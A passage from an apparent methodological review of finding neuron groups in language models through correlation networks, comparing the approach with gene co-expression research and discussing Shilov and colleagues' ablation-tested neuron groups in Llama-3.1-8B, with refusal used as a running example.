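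Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* separates signal correlation, between two neurons' average responses to different stimuli, from noise correlation, between their fluctuations when one stimulus is repeated. *Synergistic population coding of natural communication stimuli by hindbrain electrosensory neurons* attributes noise correlation to shared noisy inputs, so noise correlation reveals something about wiring. A language model has no such noise, since the same prompt gives the same activations every time. Correlation within a class of prompts therefore reflects other differences between those prompts, and is weaker evidence about wiring than noise correlation is in a brain.

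Subtracting class averages can also hide a real mechanism. Suppose an earlier layer computes a harm signal, equal to 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one, and both neurons relay it to produce refusals. The signal is constant within each class, so the correlation between the neurons is zero after the subtraction. Two neurons that respond to separate features of harmful prompts, such as violent words and requests for instructions, would give the same correlations.

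Some correlation remains within a class if the harm signal varies in strength there. If the signal accounts for a quarter of each neuron's variance within the class, the correlation is 0.25. Cole and colleagues make this argument for brains, where subtracting the average response removes only the part that is the same every time. They think the loss is unlikely to matter because brain responses always vary. Whether this holds for a harm signal depends on the prompts, so a useful dataset would include borderline requests as well as clearly harmful ones. An analyst could also build separate graphs for harmful and harmless prompts and look for links present in only one. Geneticists compare diseased and healthy tissue this way, and Masuda and colleagues say this often reveals things that differences in average activity do not.

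### Redundant neurons

Gradients take the output into account, but they measure the effect of small changes, which can be misleading when two neurons do the same job. Let the probability of refusal be

P = σ(10(A + B − 0.5))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. A and B are the activations of two neurons, both equal to 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one.

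| A | B | Probability of refusal | Gradient for either neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9999997 | 0.000003 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

When the model is given the harmful prompt, removing one of the two neurons leaves refusal at 0.993, while removing both reduces it to 0.007. Activation times gradient gives each neuron a score of 0.000003, so an analyst who discards low-scoring neurons would discard both, although together they account for nearly every refusal.

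Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, suggests testing sets of components in such cases, and also adding activations where they are normally absent. In the example, setting either A or B alone to 1 on a harmless prompt raises refusal from 0.007 to 0.993. Mueller also cautions that contributions in neural networks often add up, in which case each component has a measurable effect of its own. At the time, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Shilov and colleagues have since measured strong redundancy in a small group of neurons.

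The severity of the problem depends partly on which output's gradient the analyst calculates. In the example, the log-odds of refusal are 10(A + B − 0.5), so their gradient is 10 for both neurons at any activation. Ranking neurons can also help, because flattening at the final output shrinks all the scores together and leaves their order much the same. Neither remedy works if the flattening happens in a component in the middle of the model, because the neurons that act through that component then get low scores while others do not.

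Another remedy is to average the gradient along a gradual path from A = B = 0 to A = B = 1, which gives each neuron a score of 0.497. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this averaging reduces the problem for any score that uses the gradient at a single point, including activation times gradient. But it is slow. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the time at about 25 days on one graphics processor per task for models with 8 billion or more weights.

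Their own correction adds a second derivative, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation changes. They found that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from the rest of the network and is almost unrelated to the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, so inspecting the neuron would not reveal the problem. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. In the example above, a single step raises the estimated effect of removing A from 0.000003 to only 0.000018, while the true effect is 0.007. The estimate stays low because the second derivative is also nearly zero where the curve is flat. Correcting neurons one at a time also leaves out the interaction between A and B, and including every such interaction would require a calculation for each pair of neurons.

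Gradients can also fail when a neuron has opposing effects. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe neurons that influence the output both directly and through later components. Suppose a neuron raises a refusal score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, an error of 11%, the estimated total is zero and the neuron appears to have no effect.

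One form of redundancy in attention distorts the results of both ablation and gradient methods. An attention head's weights over positions always sum to 1, so suppressing one position increases the weight on others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that if another strongly weighted position carries similar information, the output barely changes. The suppressed position then seems unimportant even if the head was relying on it.

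### Neurons with several roles

Leiden and the tree-cutting method of WGCNA put each neuron in at most one module, even if it has two roles. Suppose U and V are independent signals with equal variance. Five neurons follow U and help produce refusals, and ten follow V and help answer chemistry questions. Another neuron helps with both tasks. Its activation is 0.8U + 0.6V, so its correlation is 0.8 with each refusal neuron and 0.6 with each chemistry neuron.

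Under the constant Potts model, adding this neuron to a group raises the score by the total strength of its links to the group, minus γ for each member. The gain is 5(0.8 − γ) for the refusal group and 10(0.6 − γ) for the chemistry group. At a resolution of γ = 0.3, the gains are 2.5 and 3, so the neuron joins the chemistry group even though it correlates more strongly with the refusal neurons. At γ = 0.5, they are 1.5 and 1, so it joins the refusal group. Ablating the refusal module may leave some refusals intact if the module lacks this neuron, and also damages chemistry answers if the module includes it.

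Neural networks may often use the same weights for different tasks. Toussaint, in *On model selection and the disability of neural networks to decompose tasks*, multiplied each weight's gradient on one input by its gradient on another and added up the products. The sum would be zero if the two inputs relied on separate weights. In a standard network with four hidden neurons and random weights, it was rarely close to zero. When Toussaint trained the network on two patterns in alternation, learning one partly undid the other. Letting the hidden neurons compete for activation nearly eliminated this forgetting. A network this small has little room to separate tasks, so a language model might separate them better.

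Some neurons matter on so many prompts that their links to other neurons are weak evidence that they work together. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Even if two of these neurons were unrelated, both would be in the top five on at least 400,000 of ten million prompts. The researchers removed all 17 from their groups.

### When correlation is a good guide

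Correlation can still make a search practical. Removing A or B alone has almost no effect, so experimenters have to ablate sets of neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B has too many pairs to try, let alone larger sets. A correlation graph helps if the neurons it picks out are more likely to contribute than random ones. Suppose one neuron in a thousand contributes to refusal, but a fifth of a known contributor's closest neighbours in the graph do. Ten random neurons would include 0.01 contributors on average, while ten of those neighbours would include two, 200 times as many.

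There are reasons to expect an improvement of some size. Neurons that serve one computation are often active on the same inputs, and the method of Shilov and colleagues relies on this. Co-activation also works well in the case where gradients do worst. A and B rise and fall together, so the graph would link them, and ablating both together would reveal their effect. Similarly, Lange and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, produced much more distinct clusters because the units in each cluster became near-copies of one another. Correlation has also helped map brain cells. According to *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data*, it was a key component, combined with other steps, of a winning entry in a competition to infer connections between neurons from their activity.

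It is reasonable to infer that correlated neurons share a function only if the correlation persists among prompts that match in topic, length and wording but vary enough in harmfulness for a harm signal to show. The neurons should also push the output in the same direction, which an analyst can check by comparing their output vectors or their measured effects on the refusal score. If some neurons have other roles, the method must let them belong to more than one group.

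A missing link between two neurons is weaker evidence that they work separately than a link is that they work together. Neurons that handle different kinds of harm may never be active together, and a backup neuron may stay inactive until the experimenter removes the one it replaces. Finding a backup requires measuring again after the first ablation.

A module that fails these conditions could still help an auditor flag harmful requests. Similarly, correlations between brain regions may serve as markers even if they have no causal meaning, according to *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* (2018).

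## What tests of gene co-expression modules found

Biologists have been testing correlation networks for much longer than AI researchers have, with mixed results. Most tests concern guilt by association, the inference that co-expressed genes share a function. By this reasoning, a gene that is co-expressed with many DNA repair genes probably helps repair DNA too. Calling a group of correlated neurons a refusal module relies on the same inference.

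### The evidence for guilt by association

Wolfe, Kohane and Butte (2005), in *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks*, tested the idea on 8,341 microarrays of human, mouse and rat samples. A microarray is a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes in one sample. They took the genes' functions from the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that assigns genes to categories such as "skeletal development". For each of 6,624 genes, they found the 250 genes most strongly co-expressed with it and calculated whether each of about 900 categories was over-represented among them, which gave the gene a score for each category.

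If guilt by association works, a category's members should score higher for it than other genes do. The ROC area measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen member outscores a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The areas centred on about 0.7, compared with 0.5 when the researchers shuffled the categories. Even specialised functions such as feeding behaviour scored above chance, and networks built from a single species gave similar results.

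A method with an area of 0.7 detects a real tendency but identifies few genes reliably. If 50 of the 6,624 genes belong to a category and the scores have bell-shaped distributions, a cutoff low enough to include 15 of the 50 would also include about 660 genes that do not belong. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge that false positives would limit the practical use of their method for many categories.

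### Genes with many functions

A high ROC area does not prove that the links between particular genes produced it, because some genes have so many recorded functions that predicting them for any function is often correct. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, ranked human genes once, by the number of Gene Ontology categories each belongs to (weighted by category size), and used that single ranking to predict the genes in every category. The average ROC area was 0.90. The test is circular because the ranking came from the same annotations it was used to predict, but it shows how well a method can score without any information specific to a function.

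Genes with many functions tend to have more links in a network, so ranking genes by node degree, the number of links each has, partly ranks them by number of functions and gives a rough version of the same list. Gillis and Pavlidis compared this ranking with GeneMANIA, a prediction program that uses the full pattern of links. KEGG, in the table, is a second catalogue of gene functions.

| Network | Catalogue | ROC area, full network | ROC area, node degree alone | Node degree's share of the gain over chance |
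|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | Gene Ontology | 0.70 | 0.63 | 65% |
| Protein interactions | KEGG | 0.73 | 0.65 | 65% |
| Co-expression | Gene Ontology | 0.59 | 0.54 | 44% |
| Co-expression | KEGG | 0.63 | 0.56 | 46% |

The last column shows the gain over 0.5 from node degree as a share of the gain from the full network. Gillis and Pavlidis estimated this share at roughly half to two-thirds for human data in general.

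As a stricter control, they also built 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its number of links but had different partners. For one function, the real network's area was 0.67, and fewer than one in 1,000 random networks did as well. For another, the area was 0.78, but about 3.5% of the random networks did as well. The function with the larger area therefore gave weaker evidence for guilt by association.

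The effect of node degree was harder to see when they kept every correlation, which is closer to how WGCNA works than applying a hard threshold. Node degree alone then gave an average ROC area of only 0.52, while a simple prediction method reached 0.71. This gap is weaker support for guilt by association than it appears, because the best-predicted functions were those whose genes had either unusually many functions or unusually few. Node degree had opposite effects for these two kinds of function, and the effects partly cancelled in the average. The same pattern could explain why Wolfe and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their ROC areas and the number of categories the genes belonged to, since a correlation coefficient can miss a V-shaped relationship.

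### A network of 23 links

Gillis and Pavlidis (2012), in *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*, examined a mouse network with 21,603 genes and 4.5 million links, which pooled co-expression with other data such as protein interactions and disease associations. They tested it by cross-validation, the standard method in the field. The experimenter hides a known function of some genes, uses the rest of the network to rank all genes as candidates for that function, and checks where the hidden genes come in the ranking. Average precision turns the ranking into a score:

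AP = (1/k) Σ_i (i / r_i)

Here k is the number of hidden genes, and r_i is the rank of the i-th one to appear in the list. A single top hit can raise this measure a lot. With ten hidden genes in a list of 20,000, the average precision is about 0.10 if one comes first and the other nine are spread evenly through the list. It is only 0.005 if the ten have ranks of 200, 400, 600 and so on up to 2,000, even though all ten are then in the top tenth. The ROC area is higher for the second ranking, at about 0.95 compared with 0.55 for the first.

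Averaged over all functions, the mouse network scored 0.047, while randomly chosen links would score about 0.002. Gillis and Pavlidis matched the mouse network's score with a network of only 23 links among 45 genes, which contains no information about the other 21,558 genes. They chose the links by looking up which pairs of genes shared the most functions in the catalogue, so they could only build this network because they already knew the genes' functions.

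Cross-validation hides the problem because it tests only known functions. Suppose genes A and B are linked and share 50 functions. If the experimenter hides A's functions, they can recover them from the link to B, and vice versa. One link therefore produces hits for 50 functions and raises the average for the whole network. But biologists want predictions about poorly understood genes, and this link doesn't help with those.

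The 23 links show that a few links are enough to produce the score, but not that the real network depended on them. When Gillis and Pavlidis removed 26 links of this kind from the real mouse network, its score fell by only 15%. Their yeast results are stronger evidence that a real network depends on a few links. They removed each of a yeast network's 72,481 links in turn and measured the effect on 1,746 functions. On average, the most important link for a function contributed 39% of its score, or 24% when each link's contribution is capped at 100%. They report that their conclusions do not depend on the choice of measure or prediction method.

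Protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together, were an exception. Their genes formed densely linked groups in which no single link mattered much. Average precision for complexes was 0.33, far above that of most other functions. This matters for correlation networks because module-detection algorithms look for dense groups. The criticism applies most strongly to inferences from individual links, and less to a group whose members are nearly all linked to one another. However, Gillis and Pavlidis warn that success with complexes is not evidence about genes that are linked to a complex but not part of it.

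A network can score low against a catalogue even if it contains causal information. One of the yeast networks recorded genetic interactions, which biologists find by disabling two genes together and comparing the result with the effects of disabling each alone. Only 3% of functions were predictable from its links, compared with 67% for a network of protein interactions.

### Testing 42 methods

Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018), in *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, ran 42 methods on nine datasets from bacteria, yeast, humans and simulations. They compared the results with modules derived from known regulatory networks, which record which genes control the activity of others. One definition of a known module was a set of genes that share at least one regulator. They scored each method by how many times better its modules matched the known modules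 than shuffled versions of those known modules. To avoid rewarding a method for being tuned to one dataset, they chose its settings on one dataset and tested them on another.

Versions of independent component analysis did best, even when the known modules did not overlap, so their advantage cannot come only from being able to put a gene in two modules. They needed many samples, though, and clustering did better when there were few. WGCNA was one of the better clustering methods, and its results depended little on tuning, but it was more sensitive to noise than most. The researchers tried 15 alternatives to the Pearson correlation in four of the best clustering methods, and none improved the results.

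On the human datasets, the methods generally did no better than random. Saelens and colleagues blame the reference network, which relied on DNA sequences where regulators might bind and contained many false links. For human data, they switched to a score that measures whether each regulator's targets are concentrated in at least one module. Their explanation is plausible, but having to change the score makes the human results less convincing than those for bacteria and yeast.

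Even a perfect match in this benchmark would show only that genes share a regulator, which is equivalent to neurons sharing an input.

### Tissue with a changing mix of cells

Most tissue samples contain several cell types, in proportions that differ from person to person. If one sample has more macrophages (a type of immune cell) than another, every gene active mainly in macrophages will appear more active in that sample. Across many samples these genes become correlated, even if nothing coordinates them inside a cell. Mixing harmful and harmless prompts makes otherwise independent neurons correlated in the same way.

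Glastonbury, Couto Alves and colleagues (2019), in *Cell-Type Heterogeneity in Adipose Tissue Is Associated with Complex Traits*, studied fat tissue from 766 women. They estimated the proportions of four cell types in each sample and built modules with WGCNA. Eleven of the 13 modules correlated with the proportion of at least one cell type. The module that correlated most strongly with the proportion of macrophages, at 0.67, reproduced a group of genes that earlier studies had associated with body mass index.

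Some of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers estimated cell proportions from the activity of marker genes, which can also belong to the modules. Forabosco, Pala and colleagues (2024), in *Transcriptome organization of white blood cells through gene co-expression network analysis*, had separate cell counts for nearly all of their 624 participants. They linked 13 of their 41 modules to immune functions or cell types, and one module had a correlation of 0.63 with the count of a type of dendritic cell. They treat such modules as a discovery, because the genes in a module that tracks a cell type may be characteristic of that cell type. Whether cell composition is a confounder therefore depends on the research question.

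The mix of cell types in a sample can also hide real coordination between genes. In a 2025 review, *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression networks*, Bruns, Li and colleagues simulated 50 samples with two cell types and seven genes. Three of the genes responded to a treatment and should have formed a module, but the strongest correlations were between genes that marked the same cell type. After the researchers corrected for the mix of cells, those correlations disappeared and the three genes that responded to the treatment stood out.

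The review describes similar findings by Marjan Farahbod and Paul Pavlidis in real data. Clusters of housekeeping genes, which cells of all types need, appeared in both whole-tissue and single-cell measurements. Across all genes, however, changes in the tissue's mix of cell types could mask co-expression within a cell type.

Other researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Bruns and colleagues cite two groups that found much the same core patterns of co-expression across cell types, but they suspect that one group got this result because it selected genes that are highly active in every cell type, which would favour housekeeping genes. Glastonbury and colleagues found that composition explained only a small part of the associations between gene activity and body mass index. Of 6,366 genes whose activity was associated with body mass index, 89% remained associated after an adjustment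 for macrophages. But that analysis tested single genes, not modules, and adjusted for only one cell type.

Some modules do seem to originate inside cells. *A Module of Human Peripheral Blood Mononuclear Cell Transcriptional Network* describes a test of three correlated genes in blood. If the correlation came from the mix of cells, people with many cells expressing only one of the genes should also have had many cells expressing only another. The researchers found no such relationship. In cells that expressed all three genes, their expression levels rose and fell together.

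*Exploiting single-cell expression to characterize co-expression replicability* reports that networks driven by cell composition and networks driven by the state of individual cells perform almost equally well on scores based on the Gene Ontology. One could reasonably conclude that composition carries information about function, but an analyst who checks a module only against the Gene Ontology cannot tell which of the two produced it.

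### When a module reappears in new data

Researchers often check whether a module reappears in a second dataset. They can cluster the new data and look for a matching module, but this can fail merely because of the clustering settings. Langfelder, Luo and colleagues (2011), in *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?*, instead take the module's genes from the first dataset and examine the links among them in the second. Density statistics measure whether these genes are still strongly linked. Connectivity statistics measure whether the pattern of links is similar, for example whether the same genes have the strongest links.

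To see whether a value is higher than chance, the software shuffles the module labels many times and recalculates each statistic:

Z = (observed value − average after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

If a module's average link strength is 0.30 in the new data, and shuffled modules average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, then Z is 12.5. The overall measure, Zsummary, averages a combined score for density and one for connectivity. *Acceleration of Age-Associated Methylation Patterns in HIV-1-Infected Adults* gives the usual interpretation: above 10 the module is strongly preserved, from 2 to 10 it is weakly to moderately preserved, and below 2 it is not preserved. Zsummary tends to rise with module size, so a score of 10 means less for a module of 500 genes than for one of 20. Langfelder and colleagues recommend a rank-based statistic for comparing modules of different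 sizes.

A high Zsummary shows that a pattern recurs, whatever causes it. A module that reflects the mix of cells will be preserved if that mix varies in both datasets, and the same is true of a module that reflects problems with sample preparation. Abbasi, Ochoa Zermeño and colleagues (2026), who defend co-expression analysis, give an example in *Representation Methods of Transcriptomics with Applications in Neuroimmune Biology*. They found five modules in about 80,000 microglia, the immune cells of the brain, and tested them on a second dataset from the same brain atlas. Four modules scored above 10, and the fifth scored above 2. All five were associated with cell stress and inflammation, which the researchers had expected because the enzymes that laboratories use to separate brain cells produce a stress response.

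Abbasi and colleagues then analyzed microglia from a laboratory that had used a gentler procedure, and again found modules, including one for the cells' normal resting state. They conclude that co-expression analysis is best practice for studying a single cell type, but accept that it gives spurious results for a mixture of cell types. However, they checked whether these later modules were preserved by using random subsets of the same data, which cannot rule out a confounder that affects the whole dataset.

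### Modules and gene knockouts

Disabling or suppressing a gene tests a module more directly. If the module reflects real coordination, suppressing one of its genes should change the activity of the others more than that of genes outside the module.

*Integrative network analysis of nineteen brain regions identifies molecular signatures and networks* reports a test based on an earlier experiment, which had suppressed the gene Tyrobp in mouse microglia and identified 1,524 genes whose activity changed. In all 19 human brain regions, the co-expression modules containing the human version of Tyrobp had at least 1.7 times as many of these genes as expected by chance. This supports the modules, but the samples' cell composition could produce the same overlap. Suppressing a gene in microglia can only change the activity of genes that microglia use, and those genes would also be correlated in brain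 tissue because some samples contain more microglia. A better control would be a random set of other genes active in microglia.

*Molecular Networks and Key Regulators Underlying Resilience of the Human Brain* (2026) covers 13 sets of results from experiments on individual genes. In almost all of them, the affected genes overlapped significantly with the target gene's neighbours in a co-expression network. But the comparison included neighbours up to five steps away. If each gene had ten links, five steps could in principle reach 100,000 genes, more than the network contains, so the result provides little evidence about tightly linked groups.

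In *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects*, Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study what gene-disruption experiments add to correlations. They generated 1,920 artificial gene networks, knocked out every gene in each one, and looked for networks whose results resembled those of a real Perturb-seq screen. Perturb-seq disrupts many genes, each in a different set of cells, and measures how the activity of other genes changes. In the simulations, 98.5% of the effects above a low threshold reached their target through at least one intermediate gene, which helps explain why direct influences are difficult to identify.

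Aguirre and colleagues conclude that experiments of this kind are critical for discovering which gene regulates which, but that data from undisturbed cells may be enough to find groups of genes that work together. This is a good argument for using correlations to propose modules. However, the test conditions were favourable because the researchers built groups into the artificial networks and did not simulate a changing mix of cell types.

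### From genes to neurons

The mix of prompts poses the same problem for language models that cell composition poses for gene co-expression studies. A module that tracks requests about weapons may be a real finding about the model, just as cell-type modules are real findings about blood, but it would be a mistake to call it a refusal module.

*Gene-Length Bias and Compartment Non-Identifiability in Cell-Type Deconvolution of Sheep Skin* (2026) compared how strongly gene modules correlated with wool density and with cell composition. Five of the seven modules correlated more strongly with cell composition, but with only six samples, this result merely illustrates the method. An analyst of language models can make an equivalent comparison between a module's correlation with refusal and its correlation with topic. Biologists usually have to estimate a sample's composition after collecting it,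 whereas the analyst chooses the prompts and can vary topic and harmfulness independently before making the comparison.

Differences in average activity can still confound a comparison of separate graphs for harmful and harmless prompts. Farahbod and Pavlidis (2018), in *Differential coexpression in human tissues and the confounding effect of mean expression*, found that 3% to 32% of co-expression links in five human tissues were specific to one tissue, but that average gene activity could explain up to 75% of these differences between tissues. Similarly, a neuron that is almost always inactive on harmless prompts may have few links in the harmless graph simply because its activation hardly varies.

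Neurons that are active on nearly every prompt are the counterpart of genes with many functions. Shilov and colleagues removed 17 such neurons from their groups, but this may not be enough, since Gillis and Pavlidis found that the relationship between a gene's number of links and its number of functions held for genes with few links as well as those with many. Ablating a module full of highly connected neurons could destroy refusal by damaging the model generally. Random groups matched only for size and layer are a poor control for this, because their neurons will usually have fewer links.

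The controls from genetics would help. An experimenter can ablate the neurons with the most links, regardless of module, and see whether refusal falls as much as it does when a module is ablated. They can also shuffle the links while keeping the number each neuron has, then search for modules again. However, one cause of the problem in genetics may be absent in language models. Well-studied genes may have more recorded functions because they attract more research, and most neurons have no such history.

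Labelling modules after finding them is riskier for neurons than for genes. The Gene Ontology draws on published evidence, most of it unrelated to the network under test. Neurons have no equivalent catalogue, so an analyst may label a module by reading the prompts that activate it, which may be the same prompts used to find it. A better method is to write the label down first, then test on new prompts whether it predicts the module's activity and the effect of ablating it.

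A shortage of samples is a much smaller problem for language models. The gene datasets in the benchmark had hundreds of samples each, while a model can process millions of prompts. This favours independent component analysis, whose main weakness was that it needed many samples. But the requests also need to be varied, because a hundred paraphrases of each of 100 harmful requests are not equivalent to 10,000 independent samples.

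Software can also record activations almost exactly, so WGCNA's sensitivity to noise matters less. Prompt collections can still leave traces like those the enzymes left in the microglia. If the harmful prompts come from a collection of short commands and the harmless ones from a collection of long, polite questions, a module that responds to length or tone will track harmfulness, and it will be preserved in any new sample from the same two collections. A useful preservation test would use long, polite harmful requests and short harmless commands.

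The greatest advantage of working with language models is that intervention is easy. The Perturb-seq screen that Aguirre and colleagues used as their model required almost two million cells to cover 9,866 genes. Ablating 1,000 candidate modules on 200 prompts each would take 200,000 short runs of a language model, and researchers could repeat the runs with different replacement values. They can therefore judge a network by the measured effects of ablation rather than by its agreement with a catalogue. They can also run the kind of control that the Tyrobp comparison lacked, by ablating an equally active and connected group from outside the module and comparing the loss of refusals.

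## Groups found in language models and tested by intervention

Several research teams have grouped the components of a language model by how they vary together, then changed the model to see what the groups do. The teams searched for groups with any recognisable job, such as choosing a grammatical form or recalling a capital city, rather than for safety modules specifically. Their results therefore show how often the approach works and what kinds of behaviour it tends to find.

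### A graph from ten million prompts

Shilov and colleagues ran the largest of these searches, using ten million passages of text and Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the token after each one. They scored each neuron by activation times gradient, which only estimates its influence, so they first checked the score on arithmetic. Earlier research had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer on addition problems included 17 of the 28, while a random 40 would include 0.08 on average. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of 15 known neurons.

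Each prompt yields a list of the five top-scoring neurons in each of 30 layers. The link between two neurons depends on how many prompts have both on their list. Raw counts would favour neurons that are on the list often, so the researchers convert each count to a z-score:

z = (observed count − count expected by chance) / standard deviation expected by chance

Suppose that two neurons are each on the list for 1% of prompts. If they are unrelated, both should be on it for 0.01% of prompts, or 1,000 out of ten million, with a standard deviation of about 31. The researchers keep a link only if z is at least 8, which here requires about 1,250 shared prompts. They also require at least five shared prompts, which matters for rare neurons. Two neurons that are each on the list for only 1,000 prompts should share 0.1 prompts by chance, so sharing just three would give a z-score above 8.

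A pair that shares 25% more prompts than chance would predict is not closely associated, but the Leiden algorithm then applies a stricter standard. The constant Potts model subtracts the resolution γ for every pair in a group, so a pair raises the score only if its z-score is above γ. The six resolutions run from 32 to 1,024. To raise the score, the two neurons in the example need about 2,000 shared prompts at the lowest resolution and about 33,000 at the highest, a third of the 100,000 prompts on which each appears.

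This graph is similar to an ordinary correlation network. Each neuron can be represented by a column with a 1 for every prompt that lists it and a 0 for every other prompt. With the usual formula for the standard deviation, the z-score is the Pearson correlation between two such columns multiplied by about 3,162, the square root of the number of prompts. The six resolutions therefore correspond to correlations between 0.01 and 0.32. Unlike the columns in a co-activation network, which record how active a neuron was, these record whether it was among the most influential in its layer.

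### Three tests for each group

To measure what an ablation does, Shilov and colleagues compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after it, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's original probability, q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. A group counts as explaining a prompt if it passes three tests, all of which set activations to zero at the final token:

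| Test | What the experimenter removes | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | D of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All other MLP neurons in the group's layers | D of at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in those layers, including the group | D of at least 0.7 |

The second and third tests leave in place the few neurons that are among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

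A model with only two possible next tokens illustrates the thresholds. If it gives one token a probability of 0.9, an ablation that reduces this to 0.33 has a divergence of 0.7 (using natural logarithms), and one that reduces it to 0.62 has a divergence of 0.2. A group can therefore count as sufficient even if the prediction becomes noticeably less confident without the other neurons.

The layer necessity test checks whether the MLP neurons in the chosen layers affect the model's output on a prompt. If they don't, removing almost all of them changes nothing, so any group in those layers would seem sufficient.

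A group can pass using only some of its layers. The researchers listed each group's layers in order and tested every run of consecutive entries, so a group with neurons in ten layers had 55 chances to pass on each prompt. With thousands of groups and this many attempts, some would pass by luck. To estimate how many, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which preserves each group's size and its spread over layers. A safety module would need a matched control of this kind. It is stricter than choosing neurons at random, because every neuron in a shuffled group had already scored highly enough to enter the graph.

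### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One of the groups influences which word Llama predicts after "an". It has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, and they promote words that begin with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Removing the six neurons changes the top prediction to "crucial", which cannot follow "an".

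The full group of six neurons passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which ended with the article "an". This shows that the group explains little else, but removing it could still damage predictions on other kinds of prompt. The count excludes prompts where the neurons were necessary but not sufficient.

Shilov and colleagues also tested whether the group matters for the article in general. They sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 and changed the probability of the model's original top choice by an average of 0.42, from a starting average of 0.57. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. The researchers also tried keeping the six, plus four neurons that are influential on many kinds of prompt, and removing the rest of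 the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers. The median divergence was then 0.053. The attention heads and the MLP neurons in the other 26 layers stayed in place, so this test shows that the ten neurons are sufficient within six layers, not within the whole model.

Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing almost all the MLP neurons in their layers, which gave a median divergence of 3.15. One possible reason is that some of the remaining neurons make other words more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. Another is that zero ablation can introduce misleading information. Removing the group did not affect a few prompts, such as "to give you an", which the model can complete with "example" because the whole phrase is common.

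The researchers then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the other MLP neurons in those layers still removed. These are some of the results:

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
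| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the group's effect alone, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. An experimenter who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

Redundancy can give neurons very low gradients, as in the earlier example of two neurons that each suffice for refusal, but the researchers still found this group using gradients. The way they compile their lists probably helped, because they take five neurons from each layer, however small the scores. The six neurons are all in different layers, so listing one did not exclude another. A redundant group of 20 neurons in one layer could not all appear on the same prompt's list.

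Other groups have much less redundancy. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing all seven changed the next prediction from "Delta" to "location". Removing just one of them, in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Refusal could resemble either group, so anyone testing a candidate refusal module needs to remove its neurons one at a time and in combination.

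### What the groups explain

At least one group explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of held-out prompts. Shuffled groups did so on about 3%, so chance accounts for a substantial part of the total but not most of it. Coverage falls to 8.7% if a single group has to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it has to explain twelve. The main analysis allows up to 128 neurons per group, but small groups account for much of the coverage, which is still 6.7% with a limit of 16 neurons.

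These percentages refer to partial explanations, because a group that passes in one layer accounts only for what that layer's MLP neurons add to the prediction. The other 31 layers and all the attention heads may contribute just as much. On the remaining 90% of prompts, the model's computations may involve too many neurons to form a small group, or the method may have missed the groups that exist. Shilov and colleagues consider both possible, and report that the results are sensitive to the data used to build the graph.

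The researchers asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to classify 5,281 of the groups by comparing predictions made with and without each group. They caution that some of the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

| Behaviour | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
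| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing split words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most of the groups affect small choices about wording. One promotes "each" only when the phrase "each other" is coming. Another has only two neurons, both in layer 29, and lowers the probability of the word "fraction". More complex groups include one of eight neurons that helps with addition and one of 42 that helps with multiplication, division and unit conversion.

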